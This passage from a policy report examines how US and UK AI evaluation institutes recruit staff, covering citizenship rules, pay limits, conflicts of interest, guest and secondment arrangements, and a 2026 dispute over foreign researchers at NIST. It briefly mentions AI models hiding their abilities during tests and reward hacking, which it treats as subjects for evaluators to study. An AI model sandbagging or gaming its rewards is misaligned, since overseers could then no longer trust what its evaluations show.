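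### Studies of leading researchers

The most widely quoted figure is that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated. It comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Using AI papers that people at US institutions published between 2010 and 2021, CSET analysts listed the top 100 authors by number of papers, by citations, and by h-index, which measures how many well-cited papers someone has written. The three lists contained 217 different people.

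The analysts then searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public sources for evidence that each person was born, went to high school or earned any degree abroad. They found such evidence for at least 152 of the 217. China was the most common country of origin, with 50 researchers, followed by India with 14, the United Kingdom with 10 and Taiwan with 9.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* dates the 70% figure to July 2023, but the analysts recorded people's jobs and countries of residence as of September 2022, and the papers are older than that. CSET makes no claim about anyone's immigration status.

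The 217 researchers differ from the people who work at frontier labs today. About 74% were mainly at universities when they published the papers. That may not affect the result much, because 61 of the 100 most-cited researchers worked in industry, and 69 of those 100 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Age probably matters more. Most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired, and CSET thinks most of the immigrants among them arrived before 2010. Those immigrants have had plenty of time to become citizens, unlike someone who finished a doctorate in 2023 and went straight to a lab.

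MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, used a narrower definition, assigning researchers to countries by where they took their first degree. Its first sample was 675 researchers with papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among those working at US institutions, 31% had a first degree from the United States, 27% from China, and 11% each from India and Europe, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). In total, 69% had a first degree from outside the United States.

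MacroPolo repeated the exercise with NeurIPS papers from 2022. VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* reported that 38% of the researchers at US institutions had a first degree from China and 37% had one from the United States. The foreign-educated share had therefore fallen to about 63%, even though the Chinese share had risen.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) describes 42% of the world's leading AI researchers as "foreign nationals" working in another country. Its data do not support that description, because MacroPolo recorded researchers' universities, not their citizenship.

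Sheehan and Zhuang later traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from Chinese universities and worked at US institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, including 41 at companies. Ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities and three to other countries. Many of those who stayed have probably lived in the United States long enough to naturalise, but Sheehan and Zhuang did not record how many had.

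Some newer figures are unreliable. Just Security cites 2024 data that match those on *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a website labelled version 3.0. According to that site, 16% of leading researchers educated in China were working there in 2019, but Sheehan, who worked on the original study, gives 37%. The site also puts China's share of leading researchers at 38% in 2024, well below the 47% that MacroPolo found in 2022, yet presents this as a steady rise.

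### Doctoral graduates

Statistics on doctoral graduates are more useful in one respect, because they record legal status. US universities awarded 2,595 doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024. Temporary visa holders received 57.7% of them, and citizens and permanent residents together received 37.1%, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*, from the federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). The legal status of the other 5.1% was unknown. NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* excludes them and puts the temporary-visa share at 61%.

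The agency counts citizens and permanent residents together, although CAISSI treats the two groups very differently. Citizens made up at most about 42% of the graduates, a figure that counts every permanent resident and everyone of unknown status as a citizen.

Of the temporary visa holders who completed science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019, 73% were still in the United States about five years later, according to NCSES (2025). If the 2024 computing graduates on temporary visas stay at the same rate, and all the citizens and permanent residents stay, just over half of those remaining after five years will have graduated on a temporary visa.

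These statistics cover every branch of computing, and many people at AI labs have no doctorate or earned one in another subject or country. But the numbers for the wider workforce are similar. NCSES found that 58% of computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates in the United States were foreign-born in 2021.

### Evidence from individual labs

The labs do not publish figures on the origin of their staff, according to Just Security. The best available evidence about any one company comes from Meta. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg named 11 researchers who were joining. Metz and Tan (2025), in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, report that all 11 were immigrants educated in other countries and that seven were born in China. Zuckerberg had personally picked them for a prominent project, so they may not be typical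 of Meta's AI staff. Their citizenship is also not public.

Visa records do not show how many AI lab researchers are foreign nationals. Meta received approval for about 6,300 H-1B visas in 2025, but these visas cover many kinds of skilled work besides AI research, and the figure omits foreign nationals with green cards or other visas.

Studies of founders also don't measure how much of the talent pool the rules exclude. Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025) reports an analysis that found immigrants had founded or co-founded 25 of 42 leading US companies, including OpenAI. But a company with an immigrant founder may still employ mostly Americans, and the founder may have become a citizen long ago.

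### An illustration with 100 researchers

Suppose that 70 of 100 leading researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated, and that the other 30 are all US citizens. The number of researchers that a citizenship requirement excludes then depends on how many of the 70 are citizens, and that data is missing. The 20% and 50% in the table are illustrative assumptions that no survey supports.

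| | If 20% of the 70 are citizens | If 50% of the 70 are citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens born and educated in the US | 30 | 30 |
| Citizens born or educated abroad | 14 | 35 |
| **Total who pass a citizenship test** | **44** | **65** |
| Total who fail | 56 | 35 |

Every ten-point rise in the citizenship rate among the 70 adds seven eligible people. The true figure could lie outside the range, because CSET's older researchers may well have a citizenship rate above 50%, while a lab that mostly recruits new graduates could have one below 20%. The assumption about the other 30 may also slightly overstate how many are eligible, since CSET's analysts left people with unclear backgrounds out of the foreign group.

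CAISSI's citizenship rule is stricter than Congress's pay restriction, which allows agencies to pay permanent residents who are seeking citizenship. Suppose that 20% of the 70 in the same group of 100 are citizens, 40% are permanent residents seeking citizenship, and 40% have temporary visas. An agency with suitable excepted-service posts could then lawfully pay 72 of the 100. CAISSI's rule would admit only 44 and exclude 56, including 28 whom the agency could lawfully pay.

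Posts that require a clearance would be open to fewer people still, but without figures on refusals nobody can estimate how many.

The labs could narrow the range without a new survey. US employers must already record on Form I-9 whether each new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or otherwise authorized to work. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could publish totals for their US technical staff without naming anyone. A breakdown by seniority and speciality would be better, because a single total could hide a team in which hardly anyone is eligible. NIST could also publish how many otherwise qualified applicants it has rejected for lack of citizenship, although that count would miss the many foreign nationals who will have read the notice and never applied.

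### From work visa to citizenship

Most foreign researchers who stay in the United States are not permanently ineligible, but the time it takes them to become eligible varies. CSET reports that about 74% of foreign-born graduates of leading US doctoral programmes in AI said they planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship when they could.

A researcher usually works on a temporary visa before getting a green card. They can normally apply for citizenship five years after getting the card, or three years if they are married to and living with a US citizen. Approval takes additional time.

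The green card is the slowest stage for many people born in India and China. Congress limits how many employment-based green cards can go to people from any one country each year, and demand from these two countries far exceeds the limit. Country of birth usually determines which queue a person joins, so an Indian-born researcher who has become a Canadian citizen would normally still wait in the queue for India.

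CSET examined waiting times for EB-2 green cards, a common category for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability. Indians who reached the front of the queue in November 2010 had waited at least four years. By November 2022, the minimum had risen to 11 years. Chinese applicants waited about four years, a figure that had stayed fairly steady over the previous decade.

Under the 2022 waiting times, a Chinese-born researcher could apply for citizenship about nine years after joining the green-card queue, and an Indian-born researcher after at least 16 years. People who completed computing doctorates in 2024 had a median age of about 31. If both researchers graduated at that age and their lab began the green-card process a year later, the Chinese-born researcher could apply for citizenship at about 41, and the Indian-born researcher at 48 or older.

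People who join the EB-2 queue now may face different waits. CSET reported a projection by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that Indians who joined in 2018 would wait 54 years. *Strengthening America’s AI Workforce* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), described green-card waits as growing. Some leading researchers can avoid this queue by qualifying for EB-1, a category for people with extraordinary ability and certain outstanding researchers, which usually has a shorter wait. Others can get a green card by marrying an American.

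The long queues affect a large part of the future workforce. NCSES's *Nearly Half of 2023 U.S. Doctorate Recipients with Temporary Visas* (2025) shows that almost half of 2023 doctoral graduates on temporary visas, across all fields, came from China or India.

The citizenship rule therefore favours people later in their careers. This suits senior advisory posts better than jobs running experiments on the newest models, for which a lab might hire someone straight from a doctorate. The share of citizens at a lab will also fall whenever it recruits new foreign graduates faster than its existing staff naturalise.

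Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more of China's best AI researchers are choosing to stay at home. If fewer come to the United States, citizens could eventually make up a larger share of the American talent pool, but the number of candidates eligible for CAISI would not increase as a result.

Of the invented researchers, the Chinese green-card holder is closest to qualifying for CAISI and could apply for citizenship within five years of getting the card. The H-1B holder could need well over a decade, unless EB-1 or marriage is faster. The London researcher would have to move to the United States and start the immigration process from the beginning.

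### Dozens of posts and a small pool of volunteers

CAISSI needs only dozens of people, so the citizenship rule can exclude half the field and still leave many more people than the centre could employ.

Suppose, again for illustration, that 1,000 people at US labs have the experience CAISSI wants, and that it has 30 posts to fill. If 44% of those people are citizens, CAISSI must recruit about 7% of the 440 who are eligible. Without the citizenship rule, it would need to recruit 3% of the full 1,000. Both targets look achievable.

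But few people at the labs will want a government job. If 5% of the 1,000 would accept one, there are 50 willing candidates, of whom 22 are citizens under the lower assumption and about 32 under the higher one. CAISSI would either have too few eligible candidates to fill its posts or have to hire nearly all of them. If 10% were willing, it would have 44 to 65 eligible candidates and could fill the posts, though with less choice. The citizenship rule therefore matters most when pay and other conditions already make the job unattractive.

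Totals like these also understate the loss in rare specialities. Perhaps only ten people at the labs have spent years studying how models hide their abilities during tests. Four to six of them might be citizens, and possibly none of those would want to move. CAISSI could still fill the post with a capable engineer, but not one with that expertise.

### Pay and company shares

Low pay discourages both citizens and foreign nationals. CAISI could not match the labs' multimillion-dollar packages even if Congress removed the limits on federal salaries, because one researcher paid $2 million a year would take a fifth of its $10 million budget. OpenAI has joined others in asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

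AISI has recruited from the labs despite the large pay cut involved. But the pay cut reduces the number of people willing to move, so every other restriction does more harm to hiring.

Researchers who own company shares face a separate barrier, because US conflict-of-interest law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that would affect their own finances. A researcher who kept a large holding in OpenAI would normally need a waiver to help test its models, and might also have to avoid some work on its competitors.

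Selling the shares removes the conflict, but a sale can lead to a large tax bill, and shares in a private company may be hard to sell. Federal employees can ask for a certificate of divestiture, which lets them postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest the money in approved assets such as Treasury bonds or diversified funds. The certificate does not compensate researchers for unvested shares they lose by leaving a lab.

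Federal ethics rules can limit a new recruit's work even after they have sold their shares. For the first year, which is a quarter of a four-year appointment, employees generally need permission to work on a matter involving a former employer if a reasonable person might question their impartiality. A former Anthropic researcher at CAISI might therefore have to leave Anthropic's models to colleagues, despite knowing them better than anyone else on the team.

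### The hiring halt of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, CAISSI's hiring halt mattered more than any of these restrictions. NIST updated the centre's careers page on 30 September and marked each of the six teams "not hiring at this time", so even an American with a current Top Secret clearance and no shares to sell had no advertised post to apply for.

NIST did not say why the teams had stopped hiring. The update came on the last day of the fiscal year, so uncertainty about the next budget may have played a part. The centre also lacked a permanent director. The wording suggests a pause. The citizenship rule will matter again once the teams resume hiring, but dropping it before then would not add any staff.

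### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISSI, then called CAISI, but Burns lost the job within days. Burns had been a researcher at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and so had the kind of experience the centre looks for.

Accounts differ on why Burns was replaced. An official told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the department was grateful to Burns but had decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department had selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still completing the paperwork and other steps for new staff. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic.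 Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes the removal to ties with Anthropic and says it came after four days.

The Washington Post's explanation is more convincing, because the department did not explain why it changed its mind and Anthropic was in a public dispute with the administration at the time. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Not all of the government stopped using Anthropic's work over the dispute. Mitchell notes a report that the National Security Agency was using the company's Mythos Preview model.

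None of these accounts mentions citizenship, suitability or a security clearance. Burns appears to have lost the post because of a former employer, which is not disqualifying under any of the formal tests. This is only one case, and a White House has more reason to be interested in a director than in an engineer on the cyber team. Even so, other Anthropic researchers could reasonably wonder whether a government job would last, especially if it began with a one-year trial period.

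Fall resigned after three months, although a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, according to Axios. In November, the Associated Press reported that the post was still vacant. A researcher who left a lab for CAISI that autumn would not have known who would run it.

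## How institutes use people they cannot appoint or clear

CAISSI's citizenship rule covers employment, and Congress's pay restriction covers federal employees. A researcher may avoid both by working with the institute while employed by another organisation. In December 2025, when CAISSI was still called CAISI, NIST told AI experts in *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* that they could get involved through guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits, as well as through federal jobs.

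A foreign national who works in the United States still needs permanent residence or a suitable visa, and NIST still reviews the background of people who use its laboratories. People without a clearance cannot see classified material, except for the few foreign specialists to whom agencies give limited access. Only some of the arrangements let a researcher keep a job at a frontier lab.

### Guest researchers

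NIST's guest researchers work in its laboratories under an agreement and do not become federal employees. They include Americans and foreigners (Child, *Providing NIST Guest Researchers with the Tools they Need*). A foreign researcher must first find a NIST scientist to collaborate with them and sponsor the visit. According to NIST's *Foreign Guest Researcher Program*, their employer can keep paying them, or they can live on an outside grant or fellowship. NIST may also contribute to living expenses. Because a guest is not an employee, neither the bar on appointing non-citizens nor the pay restriction should apply.

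Guests must still meet immigration rules. NIST and the State Department decide which visa fits, based on the visit's purpose, funding and length. Many guests come on the J-1 exchange visitor visa, which might suit the London researcher. The H-1B holder could stay on the lab's payroll, though the lab might have to update the visa paperwork for a new workplace.

NIST also checks guests' backgrounds. Its *0693-0067 NAIS Supporting Statement 2024* (2024) lists a security form that asks for citizenship, place of birth and any previous US government clearance. Foreign guests must also disclose their other jobs and affiliations, research funding and any part in a foreign talent recruitment programme. GAO criticised NIST for asking less of American guests, who can also have worrying foreign ties.

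NIST's *Safeguarding International Science Research Security Framework* (Strouse, Wood and colleagues, November 2025) sets out how reviewers should judge a proposed guest. It includes a matrix of warning signs for the technology, the organisations involved and the individual. Reviewers sort the signs into low, medium and high risk, then use their own judgement rather than adding up points. Technology with near-term military uses is a high-risk sign, and research on AI cyberattacks could easily fit that description.

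The matrix rates people by their ties to a "foreign country of concern", such as China or Iran, not by their nationality. A current partnership with a university there is a high-risk sign, and a past one a medium-risk sign. The Chinese green-card holder would therefore probably raise a concern if they had done research at a Chinese university, but might not if they had studied only in the United States.

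Reviewers can approve a guest with conditions, such as closer monitoring of computer use or access to only part of a project. They also ask who is paying, because an offer to work unpaid, or full support from an unknown outside organisation, could be an attempt to gain inside knowledge of a technology. A frontier lab is well known, but reviewers could reasonably ask what it hoped to learn by lending someone to the body that tests its competitors.

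NIST's published rules do not exclude AI lab employees, and its form for guests and other associates allows their employer to act as sponsor. CAISI has not published a list of its guests, so it is unclear whether any lab employee, or any foreign national, has worked there as a guest.

### The 2026 dispute over foreign researchers at NIST

In early 2026 many foreign guests at NIST learned that their places were less secure than they had thought. Several people told Physics Today that they had heard as early as January about a coming three-year limit on stays, which would count time already spent there (*NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens*, 2026). On 28 January, House Science Committee staff sent NIST questions about the rumours. James Kushmerick, the director of NIST's Physical Measurement Laboratory, confirmed the policy at a staff meeting on 4 February, according to researchers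 at NIST's campus in Boulder, Colorado.

Boulder Reporting Lab, a local news organisation, published the first detailed account on 12 February. Its sources inside NIST said that foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers would receive two-year agreements, extendable by one year. The acting director, Craig Burkhardt, would have to approve every agreement personally, and laboratory leaders would have to show that no qualified American was available before taking on a foreign researcher. A government official estimated that NIST had about 500 international guest researchers, at least half of them probably students or postdocs. Since a science doctorate usually takes five to seven years, a three-year limit would have stopped most foreign students from finishing one at NIST.

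The sources also said that NIST would schedule its reviews of researchers by country. It would review those from "high-risk" countries, including China, Russia, Venezuela and Iran, by 31 March, those from medium-risk countries by 30 September, and those from low-risk countries, including Britain, by the end of the year. This was a cruder test than the published matrix, which rates a researcher's ties rather than their country of origin.

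NIST responded on 17 February in a statement published by Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), saying it was developing new criteria but had "not finalized" them. The agency said the criteria matched its research security framework and that the guest programme was meant for short-term collaborations. People inside NIST said managers were already applying the changes, revising agreements and telling some researchers to find other laboratories.

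Two Democrats on the House Science Committee, Zoe Lofgren and April McClain Delaney, wrote to Burkhardt on 19 February and told NIST to stop until Congress could consider whether the changes were necessary (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026). They asked to see the policy in writing, and asked whether NIST had altered any contracts or set up an appeals process. They also warned that the policy would restrict how industrial researchers work with the agency in fields where American companies rely on foreign talent. NIST missed their deadline of 25 February.

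By then NIST's managers had begun to soften their position. A NIST physicist told Physics Today that senior managers had said on 24 February that decisions were not final. The magazine also reported that NIST scientists understood the limit to cover even green-card holders.

On 6 March Burkhardt sent researchers their first written message about the matter. Burkhardt wrote that there was "no explicit ban" on foreign researchers from any country and no mandatory limit on how long they could stay. Burkhardt added that NIST was still reviewing its security rules. According to Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), managers stopped shortening agreements and told foreign researchers that the March deadline no longer applied. But they did not restore the original end dates of agreements they had already shortened. Some foreign researchers decided to leave anyway.

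Burkhardt's written message is hard to reconcile with the earlier accounts unless NIST had begun to enforce a policy that it never formally adopted. Most of the evidence for the cap comes from anonymous staff, but they gave similar accounts to two publications, and the shortened agreements suggest that the cap was more than a rumour. The message is good evidence that no cap was in force after 6 March, but it doesn't explain what managers had been doing in January and February.

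The dispute reached the Senate on 5 March, at the confirmation hearing of Arvind Raman, who later became NIST's director. Raman, who immigrated from India, denied knowing of any such policy and promised to give NIST access to the best talent with appropriate safeguards. In an August science strategy, the White House promised to attract and retain "top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security (Graham 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*). The strategy covers the whole government and does not settle NIST's rules. NIST's page for foreign guests, updated on 27 October, still invites them to apply and mentions no three-year limit. No public report appears to show whether the researchers with shortened agreements had the lost time restored.

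CAISSI does not appear in any of these accounts. The people in them worked mainly in physics and quantum science in Colorado and Maryland, while CAISSI's offices are in Washington and San Francisco. But CAISSI is part of NIST, so any foreign guests there would have needed the same kind of agreement. A lab researcher from China considering such a visit could reasonably conclude that NIST might cut it short.

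### Fellowships and university posts

National Research Council (NRC) associateships are two-year research posts for people who have recently completed a doctorate. CAISI's applied systems team takes part in the programme, with application rounds in February and August, so researchers can join through it even though NIST says the team is not hiring. NIST's *Postdoctoral Students (NRC Postdocs)* limits the associateships to US citizens who have held a doctorate for less than five years, and the National Academies' *NRC Programs at National Institute of Standards and Technology* confirms the citizenship requirement.

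NIST appoints its associates to the excepted service, so the executive order on the competitive service does not apply to them, but the programme's own rule still excludes non-citizens. Associates become NIST employees, with pay equal to the bottom step of a junior professional grade, so they could not simply take leave from a lab and keep drawing the lab's salary. The Iranian-born American is the only one of the four invented researchers who could apply, and would need a recent doctorate to do so.

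Foreign nationals have a better chance under NIST's Professional Research Experience Program (PREP). Partner universities employ the participants, who may be students, postdocs or professors, and NIST funds the universities through five-year agreements. A foreign national with the right visa can take part without facing the bar on appointment or the pay restriction. But a lab employee would first have to leave the lab for a university. At the March hearing, Raman declined to promise that PREP would continue, although NIST still listed it in October.

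### Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and certain non-profits. Borrowed staff must have worked for the lender in a career post for at least 90 days. An assignment lasts up to two years and can be extended for up to two more, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*.

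An agency can give the borrowed person a temporary federal appointment, which makes them a federal employee, or take them on detail, which means they do the agency's work but stay on their home employer's staff. The choice matters for a foreign national because, under the US Geological Survey's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Mobility Program Guidance*, citizenship requirements apply to appointments but not to details. NIST could probably read the law the same way, since both agencies act under the same statute.

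The agency and the researcher's home institution negotiate who pays. If a university keeps paying a researcher on detail, the agency can reimburse all, some or none of the cost. Under this arrangement, the researcher normally stays off the federal payroll and outside the pay restriction. But agencies sometimes have to top up the researcher's salary, and paying a foreign national directly might again raise the question of whether the restriction applies.

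Frontier labs cannot lend staff under the Act because it excludes for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. The Institute for Law & AI leaves open whether OpenAI might qualify through its non-profit arm, which would depend partly on which part of the organisation employed the person. It expects Redwood Research and METR, two AI safety and testing non-profits, to be eligible.

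A lab researcher could resign, join METR and become eligible after 90 days. But OPM discourages assignments that mainly serve an employee's personal interests, so the assignment would need to serve a real purpose for both organisations. Arranging one usually takes three to six months, and sometimes a year. Once an agency has certified a non-profit, other agencies can accept that certification, so a second assignment should be quicker.

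### Experts and consultants

Federal agencies can appoint outside experts and consultants regardless of who employs them. This is the simplest way for an American at a frontier lab to help an agency without resigning. Consultants who work only when called on can serve indefinitely, while others generally start with a one-year appointment. The agency may pay up to the base rate of the highest ordinary federal grade, about $163,000 a year in 2025, or the consultant may waive the pay and keep drawing a salary from the lab.

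Consultants count as federal employees, so CAISSI's citizenship rule, read literally, excludes foreign consultants. Congress's pay restriction also applies to them if they take a salary. A foreign consultant who waived the salary might avoid that restriction, but the institute's citizenship rule would still apply.

Agencies also may not use consultants to do the work of regular staff or cover staff shortages. CAISI could ask a lab researcher to advise on an unusual form of reward hacking, but it would have more trouble using the same person to run routine evaluations for a team with two vacancies. Agencies have to enforce this limit, which adds paperwork, and some rarely use the authority. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, had only nine unpaid experts and consultants in fiscal year 2021.

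Conflicts of interest are a bigger obstacle for lab staff. An agency can designate someone as a special government employee if it expects them to serve no more than 130 days in a year. The designation relaxes some ethics rules and lets them accept both government pay and their usual salary. The main conflict-of-interest law still applies, and it covers an outside employer's finances as well as the employee's own. So an OpenAI researcher who had sold all their shares in the company would normally still need a waiver to help test an OpenAI model.

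### Contractors and research centres

A contractor's employees do not join the federal workforce, so the executive order and the pay restriction do not apply to them. The contractor must make sure they are allowed to work in the United States. If the work is unclassified and the contract sets no citizenship condition, a green-card holder or an H-1B holder could do it. Most foreign nationals cannot do classified work, whether for a contractor or directly for the government.

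Federally funded research and development centres are outside organisations that do long-term research for the government. The Institute for Law & AI names MITRE and RAND as examples and says that such centres have a higher share of cleared staff than other outside groups. The centres can also lend staff to agencies under the IPA. An agency that needs cleared people quickly may find them more easily there than at a frontier lab, although those people may know less about how the newest models behave.

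Contracting can also be slow, since choosing a supplier under the standard procurement rules can take up to two years. Agencies can shorten the wait by signing an open-ended contract in advance and ordering work when they need it. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that an order under an existing contract usually takes weeks, or at most a month or two.

Only officials may make certain decisions. A contractor may gather evidence, run tests and recommend a conclusion, but may not exercise the government's discretion or direct federal employees. For example, a contractor could report that a model helps with a cyberattack, but an official would have to decide how the government should respond.

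### Testing agreements

CAISI gets much of its help from people who remain employed by AI labs. In August 2024 it announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It signed agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI on 5 May 2026.

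The May agreements cover testing before and after a model's release and joint research on AI security. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may supply models with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can assess the models' underlying capabilities. Officials from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

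Lab employees don't have to meet government hiring requirements to help CAISI test their company's models. An H-1B holder could prepare a model for CAISI, explain an odd result and help fix the fault as part of an ordinary job at the company. Only the classified work would be off limits, though export controls could also interfere, as they did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

But these researchers work for the company whose model is being tested. They can tell the government's testers how to run the model properly, and they may also have reasons not to mention an embarrassing weakness. The agreements are voluntary, so CAISSI could do little if a lab assigned fewer people to the work or withdrew.

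The table compares the American arrangements for unclassified work at CAISSI.

| Arrangement | Citizenship rules for appointment | Federal pay restriction | Can someone use it while employed at a lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest researcher | Avoided | Avoided | Yes, if NIST agrees |
| NRC associateship | Citizens only | Met by citizens | No |
| PREP | Avoided | Avoided | No, a university must employ them |
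| IPA detail | Avoided, on USGS's reading | Usually avoided | No, unless the lab qualifies as a non-profit |
| Consultant | CAISSI's rule applies | Applies to paid consultants | Yes, within conflict rules |
| Contractor's employee | Avoided | Avoided | Yes, if the lab holds the contract |
| Testing agreement | Avoided | Avoided | Yes |

### Secondments, contracts and grants in the UK

AISI needs such arrangements less because it can appoint most foreign nationals to technical posts. The arrangements could still help it work with foreign nationals who want non-technical work, people who will not give up a lab job, and researchers who live abroad.

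A secondee works in a government department while remaining another organisation's employee. British departments can take secondees from private companies, which American agencies cannot do under the IPA. The law on aliens restricts whom the government may employ as a civil servant, so it may not apply to a secondee, depending on the terms of the secondment. Secondees from abroad still need permission to work in the UK. They also face the same vetting and residence requirements as employees, so a secondment would not let the H-1B holder start classified work any sooner.

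A company that lent AISI a researcher would probably keep paying them. AISI could keep the researcher away from that company's models, but then it couldn't use some of the knowledge it had borrowed them for. No public figures show how many people AISI has on secondment from the labs.

Contracts also avoid the nationality rules, because the supplier's staff are not civil servants. The vetting rules still apply to them, but AISI can limit what they see, for instance by asking a supplier to build testing software without showing it the results.

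Research grants avoid more of the tests than any other arrangement. AISI funds outside research, and a grant holder can work at their own institution, in their own country, without joining the civil service. The green-card holder could in principle contribute from an American university without a British visa or any UK residence. But AISI has little say over the daily work and cannot share secret evidence with a researcher it has not vetted. Grants therefore suit questions that researchers can study openly, such as how to detect a model that hides its abilities, but are of little use for testing an unreleased model in the few days before its launch.

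### Dividing work by clearance

In the documented cases, the institutes divide sensitive work mostly between posts, teams or agencies. CAISSI's cyber and frontier assessment posts had different clearance requirements, and so do AISI's chemical and biological team and its misuse red team. Under the May 2026 agreements, CAISSI can bring in evaluators from other agencies, some of whom presumably hold clearances that its own staff lack.

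NIST's research security framework similarly lets reviewers of unclassified projects keep a foreign participant away from the most sensitive technology while allowing that person to work on the rest. Neither institute appears to have explained how cleared and uncleared colleagues work on the same evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell how often uncleared colleagues have to work without the full results.

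That could matter a lot when a model fails a classified test. A cleared colleague can describe the failure to an uncleared one in general terms, but this can leave out small details of the output, which often show whether the model lacked an ability or misunderstood the instructions.

### Control and independence

An institute has less control over people it does not employ. Either side can end an IPA assignment at any time, and it ends immediately if the person leaves the organisation that lent them. A university might recall a specialist during an AI emergency, when the government most wants them. Guests' positions are also less secure than employees' positions. At NIST, for example, managers shortened the foreign researchers' agreements.

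Borrowed experts can lead projects but can't take over all of a manager's duties. OPM allows people on IPA assignments to set deadlines and assign work, but not to write annual appraisals or discipline federal employees. USGS guidance more broadly allows them to supervise federal staff. OPM's guidance is safer to follow because it applies across the government. Consultants cannot manage federal employees. A team of mostly outsiders would therefore still need a federal employee in charge.

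Conflicts of interest can continue after the work ends. Former federal employees, including consultants, may not represent anyone before the government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial part. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology goes further and tells staff returning from government work that they cannot work on the same matter at all. An equally cautious lab might keep a returning researcher away from the model they had tested for the government, which would make a short spell of public service less attractive to both the researcher and the lab.

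Outsiders also cannot replace a capable permanent staff. Federal policy requires agencies to keep enough expertise to judge a contractor's work and propose alternatives. CAISSI needs the same expertise to judge a lab's attempt to explain away a bad result or a guest's recommendation for a new test. While none of its teams is hiring, every specialist who leaves makes it more dependent on outsiders' judgement.

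## Arguments for keeping, loosening or redesigning the restrictions

CAISI would depend less on outsiders if it employed some of the foreign nationals it now turns away. The case for hiring them depends on how much they would improve its tests and how much danger they would bring. The most detailed public arguments are about other workplaces. Senators want to exclude Chinese nationals from the Energy Department's national laboratories, while Just Security has published an argument for vetting foreign staff at private AI labs according to what they can access.

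### The case for exclusion

A ban on foreign nationals makes sense if four premises are true:

1. Institute staff handle secrets worth stealing.
2. Foreign ties make a person more likely to disclose them.
3. Vetting cannot reliably detect that danger in people whose records are abroad.
4. The harm that a ban prevents outweighs the expertise it loses.

On 13 January 2026, eleven Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from all sites, information and technology at the department's 17 national laboratories (*Cotton, Senators to Wright*, Senator Tom Cotton's office, 2026). They wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to use the laboratories' expertise in the AI race with China. They wrote that about 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, had received approval for access in fiscal year 2024.

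#### Secrets worth stealing

The evaluations CAISI leads are unclassified, but they can still produce dangerous information. Labs may give the centre unreleased models with weakened safeguards, and a tester who asks such a model about pathogens will see its answers. Just Security warns that a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber evaluation could release export-controlled information to whoever runs it.

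Opponents of a ban can reply that foreign nationals already handle the same models inside the labs. An H-1B holder rejected by CAISI would still work at the lab and may know far more about the model than any government tester. The ban therefore does not protect information that the researcher could already disclose.

This reply does not cover secrets that only the institute holds. CAISI tests models from competing companies, so one employee might learn the weaknesses of several. Some staff also see intelligence about likely attackers. A supporter of exclusion could also say that the labs should keep foreign staff away from these models too. According to a report in The Information cited by Just Security, administration officials suggested this in 2026 but dropped it from the June executive order after the industry objected.

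#### Foreign ties

Cotton and Senator Mike Lee sent Wright a second letter on 23 June 2026 (Senator Mike Lee's office, 2026). They cited China's National Intelligence Law, which they said "legally obligates every Chinese citizen" to cooperate with the intelligence services on demand, wherever that citizen lives. They also gave newer figures, reporting that the laboratories had about 2,100 Chinese employees, 1,300 long-term researchers and 1,900 short-term visitors in fiscal year 2025.

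These figures show how many people have access, but not how many have misused it. Neither letter describes a theft by a Chinese national at a laboratory, and in June the senators were still asking Wright whether any of these people could access controlled technology. The January letter also overstates its case by referring to Chinese nationals "who will turn everything they know over to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, when elsewhere it argues only that Beijing can compel them to do so.

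Still, a government that can threaten someone's parents can pressure that person in a way most people never face, so the premise is plausible for some researchers. Citizenship is a poor way to identify them. The Iranian-born American passes CAISSI's citizenship rule despite having close relatives within reach of the Iranian government, while the London researcher, who has no such relatives, fails it.

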